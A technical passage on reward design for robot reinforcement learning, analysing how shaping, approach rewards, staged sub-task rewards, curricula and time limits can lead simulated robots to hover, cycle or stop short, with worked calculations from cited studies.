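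The solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state ends the episode. Entering the first state then earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, as in the original task. Grześ shows that the same rule applies when a time limit ends the episode. A state can keep its ordinary potential whenever the episode continues past it.

Under this rule, a robot loses the credit it earned for unfinished work. Suppose the potential is 30 minus the drawer's opening in centimetres, and a collision ends the episode. If the robot crashes when the drawer is 5 cm open, the potential falls from 25 to 0 on the last step, and the robot receives −25. A negative potential reverses the effect. A robot that stands still for 200 steps in front of the open drawer receives +30 on the last step, although this only brings its total to 30, the same as every other robot's. A learner with limited experience may still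 be drawn to that final reward, as happened in some runs of the grid task.

Cancelling the last shaping reward is not equivalent to giving the final state a potential of zero, because the sum of shaping rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on what the robot did. *AtomicRL*, which builds its potential from the number of sub-tasks completed and the progress within the current one, sets the shaping reward to zero on final steps and at time limits. Under Grześ's analysis, this could still change which behaviour is best, though *AtomicRL* also phases out the shaping during training. *Event2Reward* (2026), which adds shaping from a learned progress estimate to the environment's own reward, gives final states a potential of zero.

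### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a designer may want to improve it while the robot is learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is allowed if each state keeps the potential it had when the robot arrived there. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the robot reached the two states. The terms still cancel, even if the potential never settles down. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, however, because starting estimates cannot reflect later changes in the potential.

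Many robot learning algorithms store old experiences and train on them again, which complicates this. If a program updates the potential of the later state in a stored step but not the earlier one, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma notes that updating both avoids this error, but the robot then faces a series of slightly different learning problems. Each has the same best policy, but the theorem does not guarantee that a neural network will learn smoothly as its targets change.

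In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this kind of updating on simulated robot arms. Their system prompts a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to pick which of two camera images is closer to the goal. A second model learns a score from the answers, and the system uses that score as the potential. The system keeps the score below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which has a reward of 1, still earns a positive reward after shaping.

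Opening a drawer was one of the hardest tasks for the vision-language model. It picked the right image in 47.7% of the pairs on which it stated a preference, about as often as chance, and chose the second image in 93% of all comparisons. Shaping based on these answers still did slightly better than the sparse reward alone, but much worse than a dense reward written by people. When the researchers used a similar learned score directly as an extra reward, the robot did worse than with the sparse reward alone.

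The researchers also replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could control. In a door-opening task with 20 runs per setting, the robot learned to earn the sparse reward even when every answer was wrong, though misleading answers tended to slow it down at first. It began to learn clearly faster when accuracy reached about 60%. These results fit the theorem, because bad guidance slowed training but did not teach the robot a different goal. However, the tasks were short and involved a single object. In a long task, the delay could mean that the robot never succeeds.

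Some researchers have tried to convert other kinds of reward into potentials. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews a 2015 method meant to do this for almost any reward, and later work showing that the conversion can change the best policy. The later work proposed a simpler safeguard, reducing the shaping to zero by the end of training.

### Giving up the guarantee on purpose

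Because potential-based shaping gives no lasting credit for partial success, it can give different failed attempts similar returns. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) gives the example of a robot that lifts an object but drops it at the last step. Its return is nearly the same as if it had never grasped the object, because both attempts end in a state with a low potential. The robot receives a positive reward when it lifts the object and a negative one when it drops it, but these rewards are of little help to an algorithm that learns mainly by comparing whole episodes.

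*Beyond Pixels* addresses this by adding milestones, such as a completed grasp, to the state and giving each one its own potential. This keeps the guarantee that shaping does not change the best policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) drops that guarantee by leaving the final potentials above zero, so that an episode that ends nearer the goal has a higher return. This is meant to speed up learning, but it may change the best policy.

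*Tev* (2026), which trains software agents, makes a similar trade-off. It rewards the change in a progress score and deliberately lets partial progress raise the total reward, but any attempt that passes the final test still scores higher than any that fails. For a robot, this would rule out cycling or stopping early as the best strategy whenever some strategy was certain to succeed. If success were uncertain, the best strategy might still be to make safe partial progress rather than risk trying to finish.

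### What the theorem does not protect

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the base reward, even when that reward is wrong. The robot that rams the drawer shut and cracks the drawer's front would still have a higher return than the careful robot, because the shaping adds the same amount to both returns.

The cleaning robot that covered dirt with a rug is a tested example. Osei guided it with potential-based shaping based on the distance to the nearest dirt or to the bin, which helped it find the dirt but gave it no incentive to clean properly. Osei also compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered the dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0, and the one that took it to the bin averaged 23.9. The base reward came from the same sensor, so it barely distinguished the two policies, and no potential could have corrected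 this.

The guarantee also doesn't help when progress is the whole reward, as it was for ReLMoGen's drawers and chairs, because without a base reward there is no original best policy to preserve. Potential-based shaping alone would give every robot in the drawer example a return of 30, even the one that stands still, so a robot would gain nothing overall by shutting the drawer.

The third rule in the table, closing minus opening, is a better choice for a designer in this position. The robot that shuts the drawer earns the most, followed by the cycling robot and then the idle robot. The small extra term that can distort a base reward is useful here because it gives the robot a reason to shut the drawer early and keep it shut. *Grana* (2026) uses this kind of reward to train robots from recorded attempts. Each short sequence of actions earns the discounted sum of the changes in a learned progress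 estimate, so setbacks reduce the reward. No separate success reward corrects errors in that estimate, so whether the robot learns the intended task depends on how accurate the estimate is.

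## What approach rewards do, and what can replace them

A robot receives an approach reward for moving its base or gripper closer to an object. This reward gives the robot feedback while a progress reward is still 0, but the robot can collect it without ever touching the object. Designers who leave it out need another way to get the robot to the object.

### How an approach reward leads to first contact

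Suppose a robot starts 2 m from a drawer and rolls 5 cm towards or away from it at each step. An approach reward gives it +1 for each metre it moves closer and −1 for each metre it moves away. Each step therefore receives +0.05 or −0.05, which distinguishes good steps from bad ones long before the robot reaches the drawer. Even a slight preference for good steps is enough to get it there. If it rolls towards the drawer 60% of the time, on average it moves 1 cm closer per step and covers the 2 m in 200 steps.

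An approach reward makes the robot less dependent on luck. If reaching the drawer and then pushing it usefully each happen by chance once in 100 tries, a robot without an approach reward gets its first reward after about 10,000 episodes on average. Once the robot has learned to reach the drawer reliably, it needs only about 100 more episodes to get a progress reward, which can then guide the rest of its learning.

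The formula determines where the feedback is strongest. For three formulas, the table shows how much the reward per step rises when the gripper halves d, its distance in metres from the handle.

| Approach reward | From 2 m to 1 m | From 20 cm to 10 cm | From 2 cm to 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| −ln d | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 − tanh(5d) | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The first formula guides the robot across a room but barely helps with the last centimetre. ManiSkill's current tanh formula works well only within arm's reach. The logarithm gives equal credit for every halving of the distance, but it grows without limit as the gripper nears its target, so a designer has to cap it or switch to another reward near contact.

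### ManiSkill's staged rewards

*ManiSkill* (Mu, Ling and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version of the simulation benchmark whose current drawer reward appeared earlier in this report. In one task, a one-armed mobile robot opens a cabinet drawer. In another, a two-armed robot pushes a swivel chair to a target position. The reward for each task has three stages.

| Stage | Opening a drawer | Pushing a chair |
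|---|---|---|
| Approach | Penalty for the distance between gripper and handle | Reward computed from the logarithm of the distance between the grippers and the chair |
| Progress | Reward for how far the drawer is open | Reward for how close the chair is to its target, plus more if it is moving in the right direction |
| Finish | Penalty for the drawer's speed | Penalty for the chair's speed and rotation |

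In every stage, the chair task also penalizes tilting the chair. The robot enters the progress stage when its gripper is close enough to the object, and the final stage when the drawer is open far enough or the chair is near its target. The speed penalty matches the success check, which requires a drawer to be 90% open and stay still, and a chair to stand still and upright within 15 cm of the target.

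Mu and colleagues found that the reward for the chair's direction of movement was critical. This is likely because the reward responds immediately to a push in the wrong direction, before the chair's distance from the target has changed much.

Like Chopra and colleagues, they made sure that each stage gives strictly more reward than the one before. The speed penalty must also preserve this ordering. Suppose, for illustration, that the progress stage gives up to 2 per step and the final stage gives 3 minus the speed penalty. If the penalty for a fast-moving drawer exceeded 1, the robot would lose reward by entering the final stage at speed, and might learn to stop the drawer just short of the threshold.

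The approach term drew the robots towards the handle but did not determine how they opened the drawer. Some pulled the handle and others pulled the side of the drawer. Mu and colleagues accepted both, because the success check depends only on the drawer.

The staged reward also did not make learning easy in general. With a million training steps, a policy trained on one cabinet succeeded every time, but the success rate fell to 82% with five cabinets, 2% with ten and 0% with twenty. The researchers therefore trained a separate policy for each object.

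### Why a robot hovers

ManiSkill's current drawer reward gives the robot about 0.9 per step when its gripper is 2 cm from the handle and the drawer hasn't moved. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays there for ever collects

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99² + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90

If success ends the episode, the robot gives up this stream of rewards by finishing. Hovering would earn it nine times as much as a success bonus of 10, so the bonus has to exceed 90 before finishing becomes the better choice.

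The threshold changes with the details of the task:

| Situation | Success bonus needed to beat hovering |
|---|---|
| Endless episode, discount factor 0.99 | More than 90 |
| Only 160 steps left | More than 72 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | More than 18 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | More than 900 |
| Finishing takes ten extra steps with no approach reward | More than 99.5 |
| An attempt succeeds half the time, and failure ends the episode | More than 180 |

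Each of the last four rows changes one feature of the first. The final row is especially relevant early in training, when the robot still fails often. If it succeeded only once in ten attempts, the bonus would have to exceed 900. Even a large enough bonus has no effect until the robot has received it once.

As with the nearly open drawer earlier, the problem disappears if the episode continues after success and a finished task gives the highest reward per step. Mu and colleagues let episodes continue after success during training. They expected this to lower success rates in some cases but found that it made the robots more reliable near the end of the task.

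Another solution is to reward the reduction in distance instead of closeness. The robot then receives a total of 2 for covering the 2 m, or about 1.7 after discounting if it takes 40 steps. Once it is at the handle, it gets no more reward for waiting, so even a small success bonus makes finishing worthwhile. As with progress rewards, the designer has to penalize the robot for moving away, which potential-based shaping does.

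A penalty for distance removes the incentive to hover but can create an incentive to crash. Suppose the robot receives a penalty at every step equal to its distance from the drawer in metres, and a collision ends the episode. Driving 2 m to the drawer incurs a total discounted penalty of about 34, while crashing on the first step incurs no more than 2. Unless the later rewards make up the difference, the robot does better by crashing. The designer would need to add a collision penalty or make the approach reward positive.

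### A charger held in front of its socket

The same problem can occur when the robot brings one object towards another. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to write a reward function as code. Their system trains robots with that reward, then the model examines images of the robots' behaviour and revises the code. In one ManiSkill task, the robot has to pick up a charger and plug it into a socket with a tolerance of 5 mm.

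The robot grasped the charger by step 8 and had carried it to the socket by step 14. It then held the charger there until the episode ended at step 200 and never received the success bonus. According to the vision-language model's explanation, the distance reward had levelled off near the socket, so pushing further earned little extra reward and the robot hovered on a "high-reward plateau".

Under the published reward code, a robot with a good grip on a well-aligned charger, 1 cm from its final position, would earn up to 6.4 per step on the plateau. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding it there for the remaining 186 steps would earn about 545, compared with a success bonus of only 8. If success ended the episode, hovering would earn more than plugging in the charger. If the episode continued after success, plugging it in would earn more, and a robot that hovered would have failed to explore.

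The example may combine material from more than one version of the reward, because a bonus of 10 appears in the model's analysis. Either bonus would be far too small if success ended the episode.

In the revised reward, the vision-language model added a term that rises sharply over the last centimetre:

2 × exp(−d / 0.01)

Here d is the distance in metres from the charger to its final position. The robot receives this reward only while it holds the charger in the right orientation. Under the original code, moving from 1 cm to 5 mm raised the reward by 0.17 per step. The new term adds at most 0.48.

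A term that is too steep causes the opposite problem. The revision notes describe a robot that rotated the charger into position in mid-air but did not carry it to the socket. Its distance reward, exp(−200d), was only 0.002 at 3 cm. Changing the 200 to 20 raised this to 0.55. The new code also gave most of the rotation reward only when the charger was near the socket.

Lee and colleagues compared their system with two human-designed rewards and an earlier system for writing rewards automatically. Only theirs solved the charger task. They ran several rounds of revision, so this result does not show how much any single change contributed.

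### When a sparse reward did better

Some researchers concluded early on that they should avoid shaped rewards. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. Their method worked better with a sparse reward than with shaped ones. They took this as a sign that shaping is difficult in practice, and that a shaped reward is often a compromise on the success the designer wants. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* later supplied dense rewards for similar tasks but encouraged researchers to use the sparse ones.

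A distance reward can penalize a clumsy robot for touching the object. Suppose a chair is 10 cm from its place and the robot pushes it 10 cm in a random direction. On average, the chair ends up 12.7 cm away. If the reward depends on the chair's distance from its place, the robot loses reward on average by pushing the chair, but not by leaving it alone. It may therefore learn to avoid the chair before it has learned to push accurately. Under a sparse reward, a bad push doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot has no such reason to stop trying.

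An approach reward might not fix this, because it could bring the robot up to the chair while the penalty for bad pushes still kept it from making contact.

The 2017 result is now mainly of historical interest. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their policies from scratch, on short tasks with the object already in front of the arm. They also used a new training method to help the policies learn from a sparse reward.

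### Learning from a push in the wrong direction

That method, hindsight relabelling, turns failures into successes at a different task. Suppose the robot tries to tuck in a chair but pushes it 12 cm to the left. The program stores the attempt as a failure. It then stores a second copy in which the goal was to put the chair where it ended up, and recalculates the rewards so that this copy counts as a success. The policy takes the goal as one of its inputs, so what it learns about moving the chair to one place can help it move the chair to another.

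Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a puzzle in which an agent flips one bit at a time to match a target pattern. The reward was −1 at every step until the patterns matched. An ordinary learner solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the puzzle with up to 50 bits, a length that allows about a million billion patterns. A shaped reward based on the distance to the target would also solve the puzzle, but the researchers wanted a method that needed no knowledge of the task.

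Relabelling doesn't help much before first contact. If the robot never touches the chair, the relabelled goal is to leave the chair where it was, which the robot can achieve by staying away. Relabelling therefore reduces the need to reward partial progress more than the need to reward a long approach.

Grasping was also hard to discover. For the pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, because they could not train a successful policy otherwise. They later found that this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. The robot could then reach some goals by pushing the box before it had learned to lift it.

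### Starting closer to success

Starting an episode with the box already in the gripper is a simple curriculum, a sequence of training tasks ordered from easy to hard. To teach a robot to close a drawer, a designer could start with the gripper at the handle and the drawer nearly shut, then gradually start episodes with the robot farther away and the drawer further open. The robot would receive its success reward early and often, so it would need no approach reward.

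*LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea. A language model divides the task into subtasks and chooses what the training program may vary in each, such as the cabinet's position or how far the drawer has to open. It also orders examples by difficulty. The training program then selects starting states and goals, and the robot receives a reward of 1 only for completing a subtask.

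The researchers compared five methods on simulated household tasks. The table shows average success rates in per cent over five training runs.

| Method | Open drawer | Bowl on plate | Ketchup in basket | Stove on, pot on stove | Mug in microwave, door shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward for the whole task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse reward for each subtask, no curriculum | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |
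| Dense reward for each subtask | 99.4 | 71.0 | 29.8 | 21.1 | 0 |
| Curriculum designed by people | 99.8 | 96.0 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 89.0 |
| LEACL | 99.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 75.9 |

The second row shows that dividing a task into parts was not enough. In one example, the robot had to reach the drawer and then grasp its handle. Even once it was beside the drawer, it struggled to learn the grasp from a sparse reward.

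The dense reward solved the drawer task about as well as LEACL but did worse on the other four. Heravi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing rewards for partial progress against the reward for success, and to differences between objects, since a reward that worked for lifting a bowl could be counterproductive for a ketchup bottle. They also saw sloppier movements with the dense reward, as robots made progress without meeting every condition for success.

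This is strong evidence for curricula but weaker evidence against dense rewards. The researchers wrote the dense rewards themselves, and another designer might have written better ones. Results also varied greatly between runs. On the ketchup task, the 95% confidence interval for the dense reward was 29.8 ± 50.6 percentage points, which suggests that training succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

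A curriculum of this kind can also include a form of approach reward. If reaching the drawer is a subtask, the robot earns a reward of 1 for getting there. This reward cannot lead to hovering, because the training episode ends when the robot receives it.

The method also depends on being able to place the robot and objects wherever the curriculum requires. A simulator can do this instantly, but in a real room a person or another robot would have to do it.

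### Taking a real robot to the chair

On a real robot, a designer can program the approach and use reinforcement learning only for what follows. Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024) did this with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*. Spot practised in a pen of about 6 by 5 m, where two of its four tasks involved moving a chair between goal positions.

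Each episode began with these steps:

1. Image-recognition models found the chair in the camera images, and depth readings gave its position.
2. A motion planner steered the robot to the chair, using a map of the pen to avoid collisions.
3. A ready-made grasping program took hold of the chair.
4. The learning policy took over, with a reward based on the chair's distance from its goal.

The policy therefore never had to discover the chair. The grasping program could grab any part of it, so the robot could keep practising wherever the chair ended up. The system also switched between distant goals, because with a single goal the robot could have spent most of its time near a chair already in place.

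After 8 to 15 hours of training per run, the robots averaged about 80% success across the four tasks. When Mendonca and colleagues removed both the automatic approach and the goal switching, the robots made no meaningful progress even over long periods, and they could get an arm stuck in the railings. The test removed both features at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the automatic approach.

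The motion planner also helped the chair policies by suggesting a route to the goal, but it did not account for how a chair moves when a robot drags it. On all four tasks, learning with this kind of prior knowledge worked better than learning without it. Steering the robot to the object solved the problem of first contact but did not make the rest of the task easy.

### Starting from a policy that already reaches the object

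Demonstrations can also teach a robot to approach an object. A policy trained to imitate people closing drawers already tends to move its gripper to the drawer, so it may succeed often enough to learn from a sparse reward.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained two such policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. Both are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task, then used reinforcement learning in simulation while continuing to train it to imitate the real demonstrations.

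For a task that involved placing an object in a bowl, one study used a dense reward for OpenVLA, which included the distance from the gripper to the object, and a sparse reward for π0.5. The sparse reward gave 0.2 for a grasp and 1 for placing the object, with a penalty of 0.4 if the object later left the bowl. It therefore didn't depend only on success, but it gave nothing for approaching the object.

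Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference, but π0.5 may have needed less help from the reward. After imitating the demonstrations, it succeeded in 68.8% of real-robot tests, compared with 23.4% for OpenVLA. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 81.3% and 57.8%. However, they trained each model with only one of the two rewards and used different reinforcement learning methods, so the results cannot show whether π0.5 would have done better or worse with an approach reward.

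The same researchers also rewarded opening and closing a drawer differently. The reward for opening included an approach term, 1 − tanh(5d), which they replaced with a constant once the drawer began to move so that the robot could shift its gripper without losing reward. The reward for closing had no approach term. It depended on how much the drawer had closed since the previous step, with a small time penalty and a reward of 5 for success. A robot that hovered beside the drawer would therefore lose a little reward at every step.

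This choice fits the difficulty of the tasks. Before reinforcement learning, OpenVLA closed the real drawer in 85% of tests and opened it in 0%, while π0.5 closed it in 95% and opened it in 10%. A robot can close a drawer by pushing almost anywhere on its front, but it needs a secure hold on the handle to open one.

General pretraining was not enough to replace an approach reward. When Shi and colleagues skipped the first round of fine-tuning on the bowl task, π0.5 had almost no success in simulation after several million steps, even though they added imitation of the task's demonstrations to the reinforcement learning stage. A sparse reward could work only if the policy could already do some of this particular task.

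Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also combined a success reward with demonstrations in *Actor-Critic for Continuous Action Chunks*. They found that the learner's network for estimating future reward struggled when successes were rare, so they trained another network on the demonstrations and used it to give extra rewards at regular intervals. This gave the robot feedback before it succeeded, without requiring the designer to write a distance formula.

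### A necessary aid or an avoidable bias?

The case for approach rewards is strongest when a robot starts with no relevant skills. Lee and colleagues trained robots from scratch on 12 tabletop tasks in ManiSkill. The average success rate was 17% with sparse rewards and 74% with dense rewards written by people. Mu and colleagues also considered sparse rewards very difficult to learn from and wrote staged rewards for all their tasks. Both sets of dense rewards contained more than an approach term, so they show the value of early feedback in general.

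Approach rewards may interfere with later stages of a task because they steer the robot towards the designer's idea of how to begin. In a simulated basketball task, Lee and colleagues repeatedly found that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring how to throw it. Heravi and colleagues argue that shaping can speed up early learning but is hard to balance and transfers poorly between objects. If the robot can already reach the object, an approach reward adds these risks for little benefit.

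These positions are compatible because they apply to robots with different starting abilities. A robot trained without an approach reward still needs help making first contact. LEACL provided this help through easier starting states, which requires a simulator that can rearrange the room. Spot used a programmed approach, which needs a reliable object detector, and π0.5 used demonstrations, which people have to record.

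Neither the ReLMoGen experiment nor any of these studies isolates the effect of the approach reward. Training weaker and stronger starting policies, each with and without that reward, would show when it stops being useful.

A better starting policy also cannot replace an approach or contact reward when the way the robot makes contact is part of the intended task. Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. An early version of their reward led the robot to lean on the package with its torso instead of using its hands. The robot delivered the package every time, but a vision-language model rating the videos gave it only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Their system then changed the reward so that pushing the package forward earned little unless both hands were touching it. After further revisions, the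 score rose to 0.68.

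## Combining sub-task rewards over a long task

A robot that has to shut a drawer and then tuck in a chair needs rewards for both sub-tasks. Each reward may work well when the robot trains on that sub-task alone, but combining them can teach the robot to complete only one. The designer therefore has to check the relative size of the rewards and how the total changes when the robot moves from one sub-task to the next.

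### How sound rewards combine badly

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each centimetre it closes the drawer or tucks in the chair, and loses 1 for each centimetre it undoes. The chair is worth more, at 40 compared with 30 for the drawer, but it is also harder. If a failed attempt at the chair ends in a collision that costs 20, and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward for trying is

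40p − 20(1 − p) = 60p − 20

The average reward for attempting the chair sub-task is positive only if the robot succeeds more than one time in three. A robot that succeeds one time in four loses 5 per attempt on average, so it learns to shut the drawer and stop. It then gets no more practice with the chair and doesn't improve. If the designer doubles the weight on the chair reward, the same robot gains 5 per attempt on average and has an incentive to keep trying.

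A bonus for finishing a sub-task can lead the robot to undo and repeat its work. If the robot earns an extra 10 whenever the drawer shuts, it can pull the drawer out by 1 cm and shut it again. The progress rewards for the two movements cancel, so each cycle earns 10. The designer can prevent this by giving the bonus only once per episode.

A robot may also skip a step that the designer thought was necessary. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) trained simulated robots to open cabinet doors in three stages: grasp the handle, open the door, and bring it to rest. They left out cabinets with a single door because a robot could open these by kicking the side of the door. Their code counts the grasping stage as passed once the door is open, so a robot would lose nothing by kicking. Skipping the grasp is harmless if the designer only wants an open door, but not if the cabinet is fragile.

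Sub-tasks can also require opposite behaviors. Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, trained a simulated Fetch robot on long household tasks. In one comparison, they trained a single policy on the whole task with a reward that switched with the current sub-task. The policy learned to carry objects to the right place but never to let go of them. Gu and colleagues suggest that this was an exploration problem, since all the earlier sub-tasks had required the robot to keep its grip. Even when they forced the gripper open at the end of each test, the policy completed only 1.8% of tasks.

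### Weights that leave the chair untucked

A reward that switches between sub-tasks can also make the robot stop just before the switch. Suppose that, at each step, the robot earns

(drawer weight) × (fraction of the drawer's 30 cm closed)

until the drawer is shut, and from then on

(chair weight) × (fraction of the chair's 40 cm covered)

Both weights are 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. At step 50 of a 200-step episode, the drawer is 1 cm from shut and the robot earns 29/30, or 0.967, per step. If it waits there for the remaining 150 steps, it collects

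0.967 × (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) / 0.01 = 75.3

If it shuts the drawer instead, its reward drops to 0. Suppose it needs 60 steps to reach the chair and tuck it in, and ignore the small rewards it gets while the chair is moving. It then earns 1 per step for the last 90 steps, which is worth

(0.99⁶⁰ − 0.99¹⁵⁰) / 0.01 = 32.6

With these weights, the best policy never shuts the drawer, so it never gets to the chair.

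The designer could raise the weight on the chair reward. Any weight above 75.3 / 32.6, or about 2.3, makes tucking the chair the better choice. But a robot that shuts the drawer and then fails with the chair still earns nothing. With a weight of 3, it has to succeed with the chair in at least 77% of attempts for shutting the drawer to be worthwhile, and early in training it won't succeed that often.

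A more reliable fix is to add stage levels, as in Chopra et al. and ManiSkill. The reward at each step is then the number of finished sub-tasks plus the completed fraction of the current one.

| Reward rule | Waits with the drawer 1 cm open | Shuts the drawer and tucks the chair | Shuts the drawer but fails with the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights 1 | 75.3 | 32.6 | 0 |
| Chair weight 3 | 75.3 | 97.7 | 0 |
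| Both weights 1, with stage levels | 75.3 | 110.4 | 77.9 |

With stage levels, the robot earns reward for shutting the drawer even if it hasn't learned what to do with the chair. It also loses reward if it reopens the drawer, as long as the program computes the level from the current state of the furniture.

### Stage levels in practice

Mu, Liu and Su use the same idea with a learned score for progress within each stage:

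R = k + α × tanh(score)

Here k is the number of the current stage. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, any α below ½ keeps the stages' rewards from overlapping. With the paper's choice of α = ⅓, the reward is between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. Robots learned to pick and place objects much less well when the reward was instead the sum of the scores for all the stages.

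When the reward was just the level k, robots had limited success within the training budget. Heravi and colleagues similarly found that sparse sub-task rewards were not enough.

Some rewards need a correction when the robot moves from one stage of a task to the next. Mu, Liu and Su reprint the hand-written reward for opening cabinet doors from ManiSkill2, a later version of ManiSkill. The reward has more than 20 adjustable numbers and took its designers over a month. While the door is opening, the robot earns up to 1.5 for moving it quickly. Once the door is open far enough, the robot loses that bonus, gains 2, and is penalized for speed.

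If the door is turning at 0.5 radians per second and moving at 0.25 m/s as it crosses the threshold, the speed penalty is 0.5. The robot's reward would then go from 1.5 before the threshold to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 after it, so the robot would gain nothing by opening the door. The code therefore adds back the 1.5 lost at the threshold, which raises the reward after crossing to 3.

Gating a reward, which means switching it on only in certain situations, can also create an unintended incentive. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier navigation reward that credited the robot for turning towards its target only when it was within 0.9 m. This could teach the robot to back into that zone. At the listed weight of 0.25 per radian, a robot that arrives facing directly away from the target can earn about 0.79 by turning round, while one that arrives facing it earns nothing for turning. Gu and colleagues removed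 the turning reward and found that the bonus for finishing in the right direction was enough.

### When ending the episode pays

If success ends the episode, stage levels still leave the robot an incentive to wait just short of success. In the drawer and chair example, with the chair 1 cm from tucked and 90 steps left, the success bonus would have to exceed about 118 for finishing to give more reward than waiting.

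*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed this problem for rewards learned from demonstrations, where a classifier scores how closely each action resembles an expert's. One common formula always gives a positive reward. In the paper's smallest example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The formula gives about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the second and almost nothing for going back from state 2 to state 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 0.77, while going back once before finishing earns 1.06.

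Whether a reward is positive or negative can matter more than what it measures. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated one-legged hopping robot the same positive reward at every step. It reached about a third of the expert's score because falling over ended the episode and stopped the rewards. But when they used a reward formula that was always positive to teach a simulated arm to reach and push blocks, the arm failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

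*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that a robot can exploit the reward even when every action is judged correctly. If every correct push on the drawer earns 1 and every wrong move earns 0, the robot gains by repeatedly opening and shutting the drawer, as it did when only closing movements earned a reward.

Always-negative rewards can make failing early score better than continuing, as with the distance penalty that favoured crashing. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns of this wherever an episode can end in several ways and the penalty per step is too large. The reward for picking up an object, as printed in Gu and colleagues' paper, could cause this problem because it subtracts the *larger* of 0.2 and a collision penalty at every step. That could add up to 40 over a 200-step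 episode, while grabbing the wrong object would incur a penalty of 1 and end the episode at once. The formula is almost certainly a misprint, because the matching one for putting objects down subtracts the *smaller* of the two.

To correct the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the situation after the episode ends instead of assuming that it is 0. With this change, the arm quickly learned both block tasks. *DERAIL* (2020) provides two simple tests for the bias, in which an agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step gives +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards either choice will fail one of them.

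A time limit that the robot can't observe makes these incentives harder to predict. A robot that earns 1 per step has 86.6 in discounted reward remaining at the start of a 200-step episode, but only 9.6 with ten steps left, even if nothing in the room has changed. Because the robot can't tell these two situations apart, it learns a single estimate between the two values.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested this on a small grid with two goals, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. An agent that didn't know the remaining time always moved toward the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent that knew the time stayed where it was in those cases and avoided the penalty. In a simulated walking task without discounting, an agent that didn't know the remaining time learned to stand still and collect the bonus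 for staying upright.

The drawer and chair robot has the same difficulty. With a chair weight of 3 and no stage levels, it should shut the drawer and move on if more than about 110 steps remain, and otherwise wait. It can't make that choice without a clock. With stage levels, shutting the drawer is better than waiting, however many steps remain.

Pardo and colleagues recommend different remedies depending on why the time limit exists. If the task itself allows only 200 steps, the designer should include the remaining time in the robot's input. If the limit is just a convenience for training, the algorithm should estimate the reward that would have followed and add it at the cut-off. With the second method, a simulated hopper trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep going for at least a million steps. Gu and colleagues found that their training software treated time limits as real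 endings, and corrected the error.

### HumanoidBench's growing bonuses

Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, encourage robots to move on by giving a larger bonus for each successive sub-task. In their cabinet task, a simulated humanoid has to open a sliding door, open a drawer, move a cube from the drawer to a cabinet with hinged doors, and then move it to a cabinet with a pull-up door. At each step it earns

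0.2 × (standing steadily) + 0.8 × (progress on the current sub-task)

Finishing the four sub-tasks earns bonuses of 100, 200, 300 and 400, with another 1,000 when all are done.

The progress reward resets with each sub-task, so a robot that finishes opening the sliding door can lose up to 0.8 per step. With 900 steps left and no discounting, it could earn 720 by holding the door just short of open, compared with a bonus of 100 for opening it fully. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth at most 80, so the bonus is large enough. At 0.995, waiting is worth about 158, so the bonus is too small. The final sub-task avoids this problem because completing it earns 1,400, while waiting could earn at most 1,000.

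The reward also doesn't penalize the robot for undoing a finished sub-task. For example, the robot loses no reward if it knocks the sliding door shut again while moving the cube.

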